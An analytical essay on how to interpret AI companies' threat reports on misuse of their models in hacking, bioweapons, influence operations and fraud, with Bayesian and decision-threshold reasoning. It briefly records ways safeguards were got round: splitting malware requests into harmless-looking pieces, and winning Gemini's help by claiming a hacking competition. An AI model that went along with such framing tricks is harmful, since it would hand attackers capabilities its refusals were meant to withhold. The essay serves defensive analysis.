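"No evidence of" a new capability can mean that investigators looked where the evidence would have been and found none, or that they could not have seen it. Nimmo and colleagues describe a Russian-speaking developer who used ChatGPT to work on malware. The model refused openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that the developer had gained capabilities that public sources could not have provided, but it could not verify anything that happened outside ChatGPT.

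That finding concerns the information in the model's answers. It doesn't show whether the developer could now rob people he or she couldn't reach before, because OpenAI could not see the victims. The public availability of information is also a weak test of what someone can do, since a person can own every textbook on surgery and still be unable to operate.

Journalists sometimes interpret such statements too broadly. In October 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no evidence of attackers making "meaningful breakthroughs in their ability to create substantially new malware". ITPro's *OpenAI says hackers keep trying to use its services for cyber attacks* interpreted this as suggesting that AI wasn't worsening the situation. But attackers can make the situation much worse with larger amounts of ordinary malware.

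**"Our models"** limits a claim to one company's products. Nimmo and colleagues also describe Chinese-speaking users who asked ChatGPT how to automate mass phishing with DeepSeek, a rival Chinese model. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead. Even if DeepSeek did give them a new capability, OpenAI's statement that its own model had given them none would still be true. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) also had a narrow scope. It covered government-backed groups that used the Gemini web application, not ordinary criminals.

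**"In the wild"** means against real targets rather than in a laboratory or a test. Google's September statement therefore did not rule out that somebody was building an autonomous system. SiliconANGLE reports that an espionage group with alleged links to China had used Gemini to design a framework that would carry out the early stages of an intrusion by itself, though the group got no further than trying to build it. That attempt, described in the same Google report, is a good reason to expect Google's reassuring finding to change.

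"First observed" refers to when the reporting organization first noticed something. In June 2025, Google found Russian military hackers using PROMPTSTEAL, malware that gets commands from a language model while running. Google called this its first observation of such malware in live operations. Attackers may have used similar programs earlier, so June 2025 is the latest the practice could have begun.

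Analysts also distinguish between how likely something is and how confident they are. US intelligence agencies follow a written standard in which "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80% and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. Companies don't have to follow it, so they may use different words for the same probability. Confidence describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgement. For example, someone who has examined a coin carefully can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%.

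News coverage can present high confidence as confirmation. Google had "high confidence" that AI had helped criminals develop the login bypass it reported in May 2026. By September, SiliconANGLE was calling the bypass "the first confirmed case" of its kind, although nobody outside Google had publicly confirmed that AI was involved.

### The verdicts from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI based its first assessment, in February 2024, partly on tests in which outside security experts had tried to use GPT-4 for hacking. It judged that the activity it had seen from five state-linked groups was consistent with the test results. In later assessments, it relied more on the accounts it had banned.

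In 2026, OpenAI's threat reports turned to subjects other than hacking. The February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), lists eight case studies, mostly of scams and influence operations, and labels none of them as hacking. The June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers two influence campaigns. The choice of cases doesn't show whether hackers had started or stopped benefiting from OpenAI's models.

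| Date | Source | Verdict | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 offers hackers only "limited, incremental" help | Five state-linked groups and earlier expert tests |
| October 2024 | OpenAI, quoted by ITPro | No "meaningful breakthroughs" | Use of OpenAI's models |
| January 2025 | Google | "Productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities" | Government-backed groups on the Gemini web application |
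| October 2025 | Nimmo and colleagues at OpenAI | Attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" | Use of OpenAI's models |
| November 2025 | Google | No longer "just for productivity gains" | Attacks in general, including other companies' models |
| February 2026 | Google | No "breakthrough capabilities" yet | State hackers and influence operations, mainly in late 2025 |
| May 2026 | Google | First zero-day exploit believed to be developed with AI | Break-ins, use of Gemini and Google's own research |
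| September 2026 | Google, according to SiliconANGLE | No fully autonomous attack pipelines in the wild | Mainly April to June 2026 |
| November 2026 | Google, quoted by Otto | Full automation from flaw to exploitation "for the first time" | Attacks in general |

The meaning of "new" changed between November 2025 and May 2026, which partly explains why the table seems to show new capabilities appearing in November, disappearing in February and coming back in May.

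The malware that Google called "novel" in November 2025 was new in its methods. PROMPTSTEAL had a model write commands that collected system information and copied documents. An ordinary script could have done the same, so by the counterfactual test the Russian hackers who used it had no new capability. Google listed five such programs and had seen three of them in real operations. Another of the five, PROMPTFLUX, asked Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it, but at that stage it could not break into anything. Google's full report described attackers as "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations", while a shorter post by Google (2025) on the same day described them as "experimenting with novel AI-enabled operations".

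Three months later, Google used a higher standard, reporting that it had not seen state hackers or influence operations achieve breakthroughs that "fundamentally alter the threat landscape". A criminal gang that broke into its first hospital with AI's help would have a new capability without meeting that standard. Google's finding also did not cover criminal gangs.

### Were the earlier verdicts wrong?

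Most reports that find no new capability seem to have been right about what the company publishing them could see. The clearest example is OpenAI's report of 7 October 2025, in which Nimmo and colleagues wrote that the attackers they had banned were adding AI to their existing ways of working "rather than building new workflows around AI". About three weeks earlier, Anthropic had detected spies who had built a whole system around Claude for breaking into organisations, but it did not disclose this until November. OpenAI's statement could still be accurate about its own users, but as a claim about all attackers it was already out of date when it was published.

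The September 2026 statement is harder to judge. It may not have covered systems like exploit_agent, which work from published fixes. If it did cover them, it may already have been wrong when Google published it, because exploit_agent could have been running by then. Nobody has published the date of exploit_agent's first break-in.

Other activity in the November report certainly began before September. According to Riley, one attacker used a customised version of PentAGI, an open-source framework for AI agents, to scan organisations in Asia from late August to early October. This scanning was therefore under way when Google published its September report, though scanning alone is not a fully autonomous attack.

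If the September verdict was based on activity up to the end of June, its newest evidence was ten weeks old on publication and 20 weeks old by the day before the next report. Defenders should not treat a quarterly verdict as current for the whole quarter if they can't count on six months between a convincing test of a model and the first misuse.

Google's January 2025 forecast has held up less well than its observations. Google considered "current LLMs [large language models] on their own" unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. Developers soon released better models, and attackers soon connected models to scanners, password crackers and other tools. The forecast may have been literally correct, since it covered only current models used on their own, but it offered little guidance for the following year.

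In December 2025, two months after reporting that it had found no new capability, OpenAI warned that it was preparing for each new model to reach its "High" level for hacking. Axios noted that such models could let many more people carry out attacks. The two statements are consistent because the October report covered what attackers had already done. But a defender who had read only that report would have missed the December warning, which was more useful.

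### How much a negative report should change a belief

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that attackers are using a new capability, and a company then reports that it has found none. The company would notice the capability 30% of the time if it were in use, and would wrongly report one 3% of the time if it were not.

In 1,000 such situations, the capability would be in use in 200, and the company would miss it in 140 of those. In the other 800, the company would find nothing 776 times. It would therefore issue 916 negative reports, and the capability would be in use in 140 of those cases. The analyst's estimate that the capability is in use should fall from 20% to 140/916, or about 15%.

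If the company would notice the capability 90% of the time, it misses only 20 of the 200 cases, and the belief falls to 20/796, or about 2.5%. The two reports could have identical wording and still support different beliefs, depending on how likely the company was to notice the capability.

The 30% might be the product of two estimates. If 40% of the attackers with such a capability use the company's service, and the company would recognise three-quarters of those, it would notice 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% of all attackers with the capability. Both numbers are hard to estimate, but a rough guess is better than assuming that the company would notice every one.

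A positive report from the same company is much more informative. It would raise the belief from 20% to 71%, because the company rarely reports a capability that isn't there.

Beliefs should also change between reports because models keep improving. Suppose that, if attackers are not yet using the capability, there is a 10% chance they will start in any three-month period.

| | Company notices 30% | Company notices 90% |
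|---|---|---|
| Belief before the report | 20% | 20% |
| After a negative report | 15% | 2.5% |
| Three months after a negative report | 24% | 12% |
| After a positive report | 71% | 88% |

With the weaker reporter, the analyst should be more worried three months after the reassuring report than just before it.

Several negative reports are stronger evidence than one only if the reporters could have missed the capability for different reasons. Five independent reports, each with a 30% chance of noticing the capability if it existed, would lower the probability that it exists from 20% to about 5%. If all five companies would miss it for the same reason, for instance because the attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, the later reports add almost nothing to the first, and the probability stays near 15%. Quoting the same verdict from OpenAI, Google and a dozen news articles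 can therefore make readers much more certain than the evidence justifies.

### How one verdict shapes the next

People tend to stay too close to whatever number or judgement they start from, which psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at an irrelevant number, either 10 or 65, and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

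An earlier threat report is relevant to the next one, so analysts are right to start from it. But they may then adjust too little, asking whether the latest case is dramatic enough to overturn the earlier conclusion rather than what all the evidence shows.

Suppose five independent clues turn up over a year, each twice as likely if attackers have a new capability as if they don't. An analyst who initially puts the probability of a new capability at 20% should reach 89% after combining all five. If the analyst instead considers each clue separately, finds it unconvincing and returns to 20%, the estimate never rises above 33%.

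Anchoring could have influenced one of the assessments in Google's November 2025 report. A group with suspected links to China used Gemini at several stages of an intrusion, including on cloud systems and other technology it did not know well. Google wrote that this resembled its January findings about productivity rather than novel capabilities. That may be right, since a state-backed group could perhaps have trained someone or brought in a specialist. But if AI had given the group a new capability, an analyst would also expect to see it start working on unfamiliar systems, so the resemblance to the January findings doesn't rule that out. In the same report, Google described an Iranian group's move from public hacking tools to its own malware as "an evolution in the group's capability". There is no proof that anchoring influenced either judgement.

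Repeating a finding can also raise the standard of proof for reversing it. A company that has reported "only productivity gains" four times can do so a fifth time with little argument, but a reversal will attract criticism and needs very strong evidence. If this caution cuts the chance of a false alarm from 3% to 1% but also cuts the chance of reporting a real capability from 30% to 10%, a reader who saw a 20% chance of a new capability should lower that estimate only to 18.5% after a negative report.

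### Israel's assumptions in 1973

Before the war of October 1973, Israel's military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. These two assumptions became known as "the concept".

The first assumption came from good sources and had been correct. But in late 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, decided to fight a limited war without waiting for all the weapons. Israeli analysts received signs of this change and kept the old assumption.

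Military intelligence had also recently been proved right. In spring 1973 there were reports that Egypt was about to attack. Military intelligence thought war unlikely, the army prepared anyway at considerable expense, and no attack came. This made the next reassuring assessment easier to believe.

By early October 1973, Egypt and Syria had massed troops near the front lines, and the families of Soviet advisers were leaving both countries. Israeli intelligence explained the Egyptian movements as an exercise. On 5 October, the day before Egypt and Syria attacked, it still rated the probability of war as low.

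A state inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed the intelligence branch's persistent faith in the concept. The political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph adds another cause in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005). Israel had special listening devices in Egypt that were meant to warn of war. According to Bar-Joseph, the head of military intelligence left them switched off for most of the crisis, while his superiors believed they were on and were reassured by the lack of warnings.

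Israel had far more evidence in 1973 than analysts of AI misuse usually have, and hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. But the same sequence could easily recur. A judgement starts out correct, a false alarm strengthens it, and analysts explain away the first evidence that conditions have changed. One way to guard against this is to list, with each finding of no new capability, the observations that would overturn it.

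### When people see a new capability too soon

Analysts who have learned to distrust negative verdicts can make the opposite mistake. Two cases from 2025 show how.

In August 2025 the security firm ESET reported what it called the first known AI-powered ransomware, PromptLock. The program used a language model to write the scripts that searched a computer, copied files and encrypted them. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files for scanning. The firm had seen no attacks using it and said it looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work, but many headlines left that out.

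Researchers at New York University built PromptLock as the prototype for the *Ransomware 3.0* study discussed earlier. They uploaded it to VirusTotal during testing, and nothing in the file identified it as academic work. ESET updated its account within about a week. In November, Google listed PromptLock as experimental and as a proof of concept.

ESET was right about how the program worked but wrongly assumed that criminals had made it. An unknown file on a scanning service shows only that somebody uploaded it. The discovery was good evidence that AI-driven ransomware was technically possible, but it gave no indication that any gang had it.

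The second case is *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management and Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk. It examined about 2,800 ransomware attacks and linked 80% of them to AI. That autumn Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign, objected that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. The paper even included Emotet, a malware operation he considered long dead. MIT withdrew the paper from its website.

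The paper counted attacks by groups that used AI rather than attacks that relied on AI. Better evidence about the gangs would not have fixed this problem. Suppose ten gangs carry out 100 attacks each, and eight of the gangs have used a chatbot once to translate a ransom note. The paper's method would count 80% of the 1,000 attacks as "AI-driven", although AI may have made no difference to any of them.

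The same method would now give an even higher figure. In The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), Google's Hultquist says "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". If so, 100% of ransomware attacks come from groups that use AI. That figure would show how common AI use has become, not whether AI has given attackers new capabilities. The paper's withdrawal also doesn't show that the true share of attacks that depended on AI was small, because nobody had measured it.

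### What reporters stand to gain

AI companies have reasons to play down misuse, because a finding that attackers gained nothing new suggests that the company's safeguards work and weakens the case for regulation. Google's January 2025 report credited Gemini's safety measures with restricting content that would have made attackers more capable. IBTimes UK's *Google Gemini AI Successfully Defends Against Hackers* presented this as a success and added that none of the attempts had led to significant cyberattacks. Google had said only that the groups weren't developing novel capabilities, and groups without them can still do serious damage.

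Security vendors usually gain from alarm because frightened customers buy protection, so Safe Security had an interest in a high figure for AI-driven ransomware. But vendors also lose credibility when an alarm proves false, which gave ESET a reason to correct its account quickly.

Google is both an AI company and a security vendor, so it has incentives both to play down AI misuse and to emphasize it. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced that autonomous attacks had arrived and promoted Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini to stop them. An alarming finding helps to sell that product, especially if the attackers used another company's model.

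Statements that go against the reporter's own interests are therefore the most credible. In November 2025, Google disclosed that Gemini had refused to help a Chinese-linked group attack a system, then gave useful advice when the group claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition. This embarrassed Google, which had little reason to invent it. Google's belief that Gemini played no part in the login bypass of May 2026 may be true, but it is more convenient for Google, and outsiders can't check it.

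Incentives also affect what a company publishes. One of the two influence campaigns in OpenAI's June 2026 report was linked to accounts that spread false claims about OpenAI, so the company had an interest in the subject. It still reported that most of the posts had attracted little or no attention. That disclosure is to OpenAI's credit, but readers can't tell from it how many hacking cases the company left out.

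An analyst can use a reporter's incentives to decide where to look for outside evidence, but not to determine how far to adjust a verdict. If an AI company gives a reassuring verdict, the analyst can check with victims and security firms, who may have seen attacks that used other models. If a vendor gives an alarming one, the analyst can look for proof that an attack happened and that AI made a difference to it.

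### Wording that avoids both errors

A useful negative report specifies who looked, what they examined, the period it covered and what they would probably have missed. A provider might write: "From April to June, we examined 400 accounts that we had banned for hacking. We found no user who clearly did something they could not have done without our model. We would probably have noticed a user who ran a whole intrusion through our service, but we would not have noticed one who used it only for coding. We also seldom know what happened to the victims."

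This statement is longer than "we found no novel capabilities", but it lets readers estimate how likely the provider would have been to notice one. A provider that can estimate that likelihood should publish its estimate, even if the range is as wide as 20 to 50%.

People who summarise reports can keep the same limits in far fewer words.

| Case | Wording that goes too far | Wording the evidence supports |
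|---|---|---|
| Google, January 2025 | AI gives hackers nothing new | Google saw no new capabilities among government-backed groups using the Gemini web application |
| Google, September 2026 | Nobody is running fully autonomous attacks | Google had not seen any against real targets, but one group had tried to build a system for the early stages |
| PromptLock, August 2025 | Criminals have AI-powered ransomware | Somebody has built a prototype; its maker is unknown and there are no known victims |
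| The withdrawn paper, 2025 | AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks | Many gangs may use AI for something; nobody has measured how many attacks depended on it |

The wording for PromptLock would have been accurate both before and after the university researchers came forward, apart from the words about its maker.

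## Judging misuse outside hacking: biological weapons, influence operations and fraud

An analyst can check a report about hacking by looking for a victim, a log or malware. Other kinds of misuse leave different evidence. Biological attacks are too rare to study this way. Influence operations leave plenty of posts but little evidence of whether anyone believed them. Fraud victims know how much they lost, but rarely whether the thief used AI.

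### Biological weapons: trials instead of incidents

Suppose a serious biological attack happens once every 20 years on average, and AI triples the rate. The chance of no attack in the next five years would still be 47%, compared with 78% at the old rate. An analyst who waited for the number of attacks to rise could wait a long time, and the first attack could kill a great many people.

Researchers therefore run trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then compare the results. The group without AI shows how well people would have done without it, which analysts can only estimate for a real gang of hackers.

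*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters off, and 76 to a group that had only the internet. The staff who graded the results did not know who had used AI.

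Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These results show no sign of uplift, but they are weak evidence against it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. They later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

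Other results suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% succeeded in growing cells with AI, compared with 55% without it. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

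AI helped much more in a study of work done entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biological security, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. They also outperformed experts using only the internet on three of the four sets where this comparison was possible.

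One figure measures correct answers and the other measures completed experiments. But the gap makes sense if novices are held back mainly by a lack of practical skill. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical work. A test made up only of questions could therefore exaggerate what a novice can do in a laboratory.

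The laboratory result is also old: the trial ended in August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case. The estimate also doesn't cover trained scientists, who can recognise a model's mistakes and already have the practical skills.

### How companies use the trials

Anthropic ran a trial of this kind before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan, with or without the model. Anthropic had judged that a fivefold improvement would add significant risk and that up to 2.8 times would be acceptable. The result was about 2.5 times, close enough to the lower limit that Anthropic did not rule out the danger and released the model with stronger safeguards.

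According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies also added safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A tripwire (a threshold with a response attached) normally requires evidence that a model is dangerous, but these companies acted because they could not show that their models were safe. That is sensible when a missed warning could lead to many deaths, but it means that stronger safeguards don't prove that a model gives attackers a new capability.

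The choice of baseline matters as much as the threshold. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Suppose a company instead compared each new model with the one before it, and each raised novices' success by a factor of 1.4. No single comparison would look alarming, but after five models novices' success would have risen by a factor of about 5.4 (1.4^5). Comparing every model with the same baseline would show the full increase.

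Concern has since spread from novices to skilled users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) states that tests clearly put the company's 2025 models well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic can no longer give that assurance for its current models, so it restricts a wide range of biological questions on the most capable ones.

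Account records are harder to interpret in biology than in hacking. A request for help stealing passwords from a stranger's network has few innocent explanations, but the same biological research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial states' institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It also published five more worrying cases, without claiming that the scientists intended harm. In one, its filters kept a researcher on its weakest models, and Anthropic judged that the help was mostly clerical. These cases are evidence that researchers linked to states want American models and will evade restrictions to get them, but not that anyone has gained the ability to make a weapon.

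### Influence operations: counting posts or changed minds

In an influence operation, a government, company or political group secretly tries to sway public opinion, often through fake accounts and news sites. In May 2026, Google reported that propagandists were using its models for research, writing and translation, but that none of these attempts had produced "breakthrough capabilities". It had not found the generated content in circulation. Separately, it found that a pro-Russian campaign had probably cloned a real journalist's voice and added it to a genuine news video. The campaign had been faking news videos for years, so this improved on a method it already used.

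In November, Google described a much larger project. A commercial contractor was using Gemini to help build a platform that could run more than 100,000 social media accounts through remotely operated phones, Riley reports. Networks of this size aren't new. In 2017, researchers described a network of about 350,000 Twitter accounts that posted quotations from Star Wars novels. A simple program can run that many accounts if they only repeat text. It would be new for one contractor to run 100,000 accounts that each hold a sensible conversation, remember it and adapt to the other person. If one employee could manage 50 such accounts by hand, the contractor would need 2,000 employees. But the figure of 100,000 is what the platform is designed to run, and it doesn't show how many people the accounts reached.

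Large influence operations often reach almost nobody. Anthropic found one that had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, with little visible response from real readers. Another, aimed at Malaysia, had about 1,000 fake accounts. Its control panel let customers set the number of artificial views a post would receive, and view counts are a poor measure of influence when the operator can fake them.

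Investigators often use the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation has spread, from one group on one platform (category one) to a policy response or a call for violence (category six). Anthropic put both of these operations in category two. It put a Russian operation in the Central African Republic in category four, because a radio station broadcast its content every day. But Anthropic often detects operations during preparation, so its cases may make AI-assisted propaganda look less successful than it is.

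OpenAI has recently given campaigns higher ratings. In October 2026, it rated two campaigns four and five out of six, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026), which calls them the first high-impact campaigns the company has reported. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes how the Russian and Iranian operators used invented journalists and a think tank. Investigators can count the editors who accept an invented journalist's article. If they also knew how many editors had rejected such articles, they could compare the acceptance rate with that of earlier campaigns whose operators wrote everything themselves. A sharp rise would be better evidence of a new capability than another 100,000 accounts.

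The scale can also miss serious harm to a few people. In one case, Anthropic found that operators had copied a real activist's account and used the copy to hold live conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran. An operation like this can put someone in danger even if it reaches only a handful of people.

### Can AI change people's minds?

Chatbots can persuade people in experiments. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026) discuss research in which chatbots shifted voters' preferences between candidates and lastingly weakened belief in conspiracy theories. In one of these experiments (Lin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), about 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Hackenburg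 and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

These participants had agreed to talk with a chatbot, whereas a propagandist first has to get people's attention. Suppose fake accounts approach a million voters, one in 100 replies, and one in 50 of those changes their vote. The operation gains 200 votes. That could decide a very close local election, but not most national ones. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

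To answer this question, researchers would have to compare people who saw a real campaign with similar people who did not. Eady and colleagues did this for Russia's campaign on Twitter before the 2016 US election, in a paper in *Nature Communications* (2023). They surveyed the same Americans more than once, matched their answers with the posts in their Twitter feeds, and found no meaningful link between seeing Russian posts and changes in attitudes or voting. A similar study that found a clear effect from an AI-run campaign would be strong evidence of a new capability, if it ruled out other differences between the groups as the cause.

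When a social media company removes a network of fake accounts, it could make the comparison fairer by surveying people who saw the network's posts on its last day and similar people who would have seen them the next day. The survey should ask how people intend to vote and what they think other people believe, since thousands of fake accounts might make an unpopular opinion look popular without persuading anyone directly. The company should repeat the questions a month later, because a change of mind may not last until an election.

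*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025) proposes standard tests of how persuasive models are and an "AI Influence Observatory" to monitor campaigns. The tests would have the same weakness as the biological trials they resemble. A model's success in persuading willing participants doesn't show that its operator can persuade strangers who aren't inclined to pay attention.

### Fraud: known losses, unknown causes

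Consumers reported fraud losses of $12.5 billion to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2024, up 25% from about $10 billion in 2023. The number of reports stayed at around 2.6 million, but the share of reports in which people said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%.

These figures imply that the number of people reporting a loss rose from about 700,000 to 990,000, while their average loss fell from roughly $14,200 to $12,700. More convincing scams could have caused this pattern, and AI could have made them more convincing. But the pattern would look the same if people who recognised a scam in time had become less likely to report it, or if criminals had found easier ways to collect payments. Bengio and colleagues found that AI-assisted fraud is well documented but that systematic data on how common it is remain limited.

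Asking fraud victims which check they relied on would be more useful than asking whether the criminal used AI. Many victims can't tell, and a criminal who used a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email might have succeeded without it. If a growing number of people lost money after checking a caller's identity in a way that used to work, the data would show a new kind of fraud even if total fraud stayed the same.

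The theft from the engineering company Arup in early 2024 shows what such a check looks like. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction and suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the company's finance chief and other colleagues. The employee afterwards made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25 million). Police believed the criminals had made the fake video in advance from public recordings.

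The amount stolen from Arup doesn't make this a new kind of fraud, since a Lithuanian man stole more than $100 million from Google and Facebook between 2013 and 2015 with fake invoices. The fake video also had a precedent. From 2015, a gang impersonated France's defence minister, in some cases on video calls with a silicone mask, and took more than €50 million from wealthy victims. Without AI, faking several of an employee's colleagues on the same call, as the Arup criminals did, would have been much harder than faking one well-known face. If they needed AI to do it, the capability was new to them and perhaps to the world.

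The fraud at Arup worked because a familiar face on a call was assumed to be genuine. Hanging up and calling the finance chief on a known number would probably have stopped it. A loss at a company that requires this check is a much stronger warning than a loss at one that doesn't, because AI-generated video alone would not have been enough to get past it.

AI can also create new victims by reducing the labor needed for conversation. Anthropic found a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, where about three in four profiles were AI personas posing as people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. Users paid to keep talking. At one message a minute for eight hours a day, the studio would have needed about 350 employees working every day to handle that many messages.

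Large criminal groups already employ that many people, so for them AI would mainly save wages. But a small studio might not have been able to run such a business without AI. The studio still hired real people for live video calls, because suspicious users could ask for one. If AI personas start passing live video checks, dating sites will lose a defence that currently works against this kind of operation.

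### Whether a warning can come in time

| Kind of misuse | Earliest useful sign | Could it come before serious harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Trials and tests of models | Yes, but if the tests miss the danger, the next sign may be an attack |
| Influence operations | Accounts and tools that operators are preparing | Often, though it doesn't show whether the operation will work |
| Fraud | Reports from the first victims | Too late for them, but early enough to protect many others |
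| Cyberattacks | Tests of models, then early intrusions | Usually for attacks that spread over months, less reliably for one attack on a power grid |

Banks can learn from the first cases of a new fraud, but governments can't plan to learn about biological weapons this way. Each theft harms a limited number of people, and a new check can stop the next one. Cyberattacks fall between the two. A criminal campaign against thousands of small companies gives defenders time to react, but a first attack that shuts down hospitals could do most of its damage before anyone understands it. For attacks like that, defenders have to rely more on testing AI models, as they do for biological weapons, and accept that some precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary.

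A social media company can remove an influence network before an election without knowing whether it would have changed any votes. Removing fake accounts has little downside, and an election can't be held again if researchers find a year later that a campaign changed it. But if nobody measures the effect of these campaigns, the next warning will be no easier to judge.

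## Deciding when the evidence is strong enough to act

Defenders who accept that some precautions will turn out to be unnecessary still have to choose which ones to take. They may never get proof that attackers have a new capability, because whether a capability is new often depends on what unknown people could do before. A hospital that waits for proof accepts the risk of an attack in the meantime.

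### The price of waiting for proof

A defender should act when

p × L > C

where *p* is the probability that attackers have the new capability, *L* is the loss that acting would avert if they do, and *C* is the cost of acting. Suppose a company can install a fix tonight instead of in its normal monthly round. This emergency patching costs $1 million in overtime and interrupted work, and would avert $20 million of losses if attackers have the capability. The company should patch if the probability is above 1/20, or 5%.

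If the probability is 30% and the company waits, it saves the $1 million cost of patching but gives up an expected benefit of $6 million. A manager who insists on being 95% sure before patching is acting as if the patch cost $19 million.

*L* is usually much smaller than the damage from a successful attack, because the attack might not happen and the precaution might not stop it. For example, a break-in might cost the company $100 million. If attackers with the capability have a 25% chance of breaking in before the company patches and a 5% chance afterwards, patching lowers the expected loss by 20% of $100 million, so *L* is $20 million.

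Many precautions also help against familiar attacks. If emergency patching would avert $400,000 of losses even without a new capability, the threshold falls from 5% to about 3%. If it would avert more than $1 million of those losses, the company should patch regardless of what it believes about AI.

Sometimes it is better to wait briefly for more evidence. At a probability of 10%, patching now has an expected net benefit of $1 million (10% of $20 million, minus the $1 million cost). Suppose an investigation will settle the matter in two weeks, and the company will patch only if the capability is real. If patching then would still avert $15 million, waiting is worth 10% of $14 million, or $1.4 million, so the company should wait. If it would avert only $8 million, waiting is worth $700,000, so the company should patch now.

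Nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely, but decisions often don't require it. An analyst who estimates 10% and one who estimates 40% can still agree on a precaution that is worth taking at 5% or more. The weak negative report discussed earlier, which lowered an estimate from 20% to 15%, would not change that decision either.

### How the threshold moves for AI companies and governments

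Suppose an AI company could limit hacking help to verified customers, at a cost of $30 million in lost sales. If attackers have gained a new capability from its model and can't get it elsewhere, the restriction would avert $100 million of damage, so it is worth its cost if the probability that they have gained the capability is above a threshold of 30%. But if 60% of the attackers would switch to an open-weight model, the restriction would avert only $40 million, and the threshold rises to 75%.

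Most of this damage falls on people outside the company. If the company would lose only $10 million through lawsuits and a worse reputation, it has no financial reason to spend $30 million, even if it is certain attackers have the capability. This is a good argument for setting thresholds in advance and having outsiders check whether a company has crossed them.

Restrictions also take tools away from defenders. OpenAI's April 2026 plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, argues against confining advanced hacking models to a few partners, because criminals will use whatever else is available. Its milder measures include lowering usage limits, asking users to prove their identity again and moving them to a less powerful level of access. If one of these costs $500,000 and would avert $10 million in losses, the threshold for using it is a 5% chance that the threat is real. A company can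 therefore take mild steps early and wait for stronger evidence before taking more expensive ones.

A government should count the losses and costs to everyone. A public warning costs little to write, but if it leads 2,000 companies to spend $1 million each on emergency patching, the total cost is $2 billion. If patching would avert $20 million in losses at each company, the threshold is still 5%. If only a quarter of the companies run the vulnerable software but all of them spend the $1 million, the total benefit is a quarter as large and the threshold rises to 20%. Warning only the companies that run the software brings it back to 5%.

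For rare disasters, a government may have to act on very weak evidence. If spending $200 million to separate power stations' control systems from the internet would prevent a $20 billion blackout, the spending is justified once the chance of that blackout reaches 1%. Most warnings at that level would be false alarms, which make the next warning easier to dismiss, as Israel found in 1973. Officials should therefore tell people how uncertain a warning is.

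### A one-page watch list

An organisation can agree on tripwires before an alarming report arrives. An asterisk in the table marks a trigger level taken from a published source. The other levels are examples, and each organisation would have to adjust them to its own costs.

| Indicator | Who can see it | Trigger level | Likeliest innocent explanation | First response | Stand down when |
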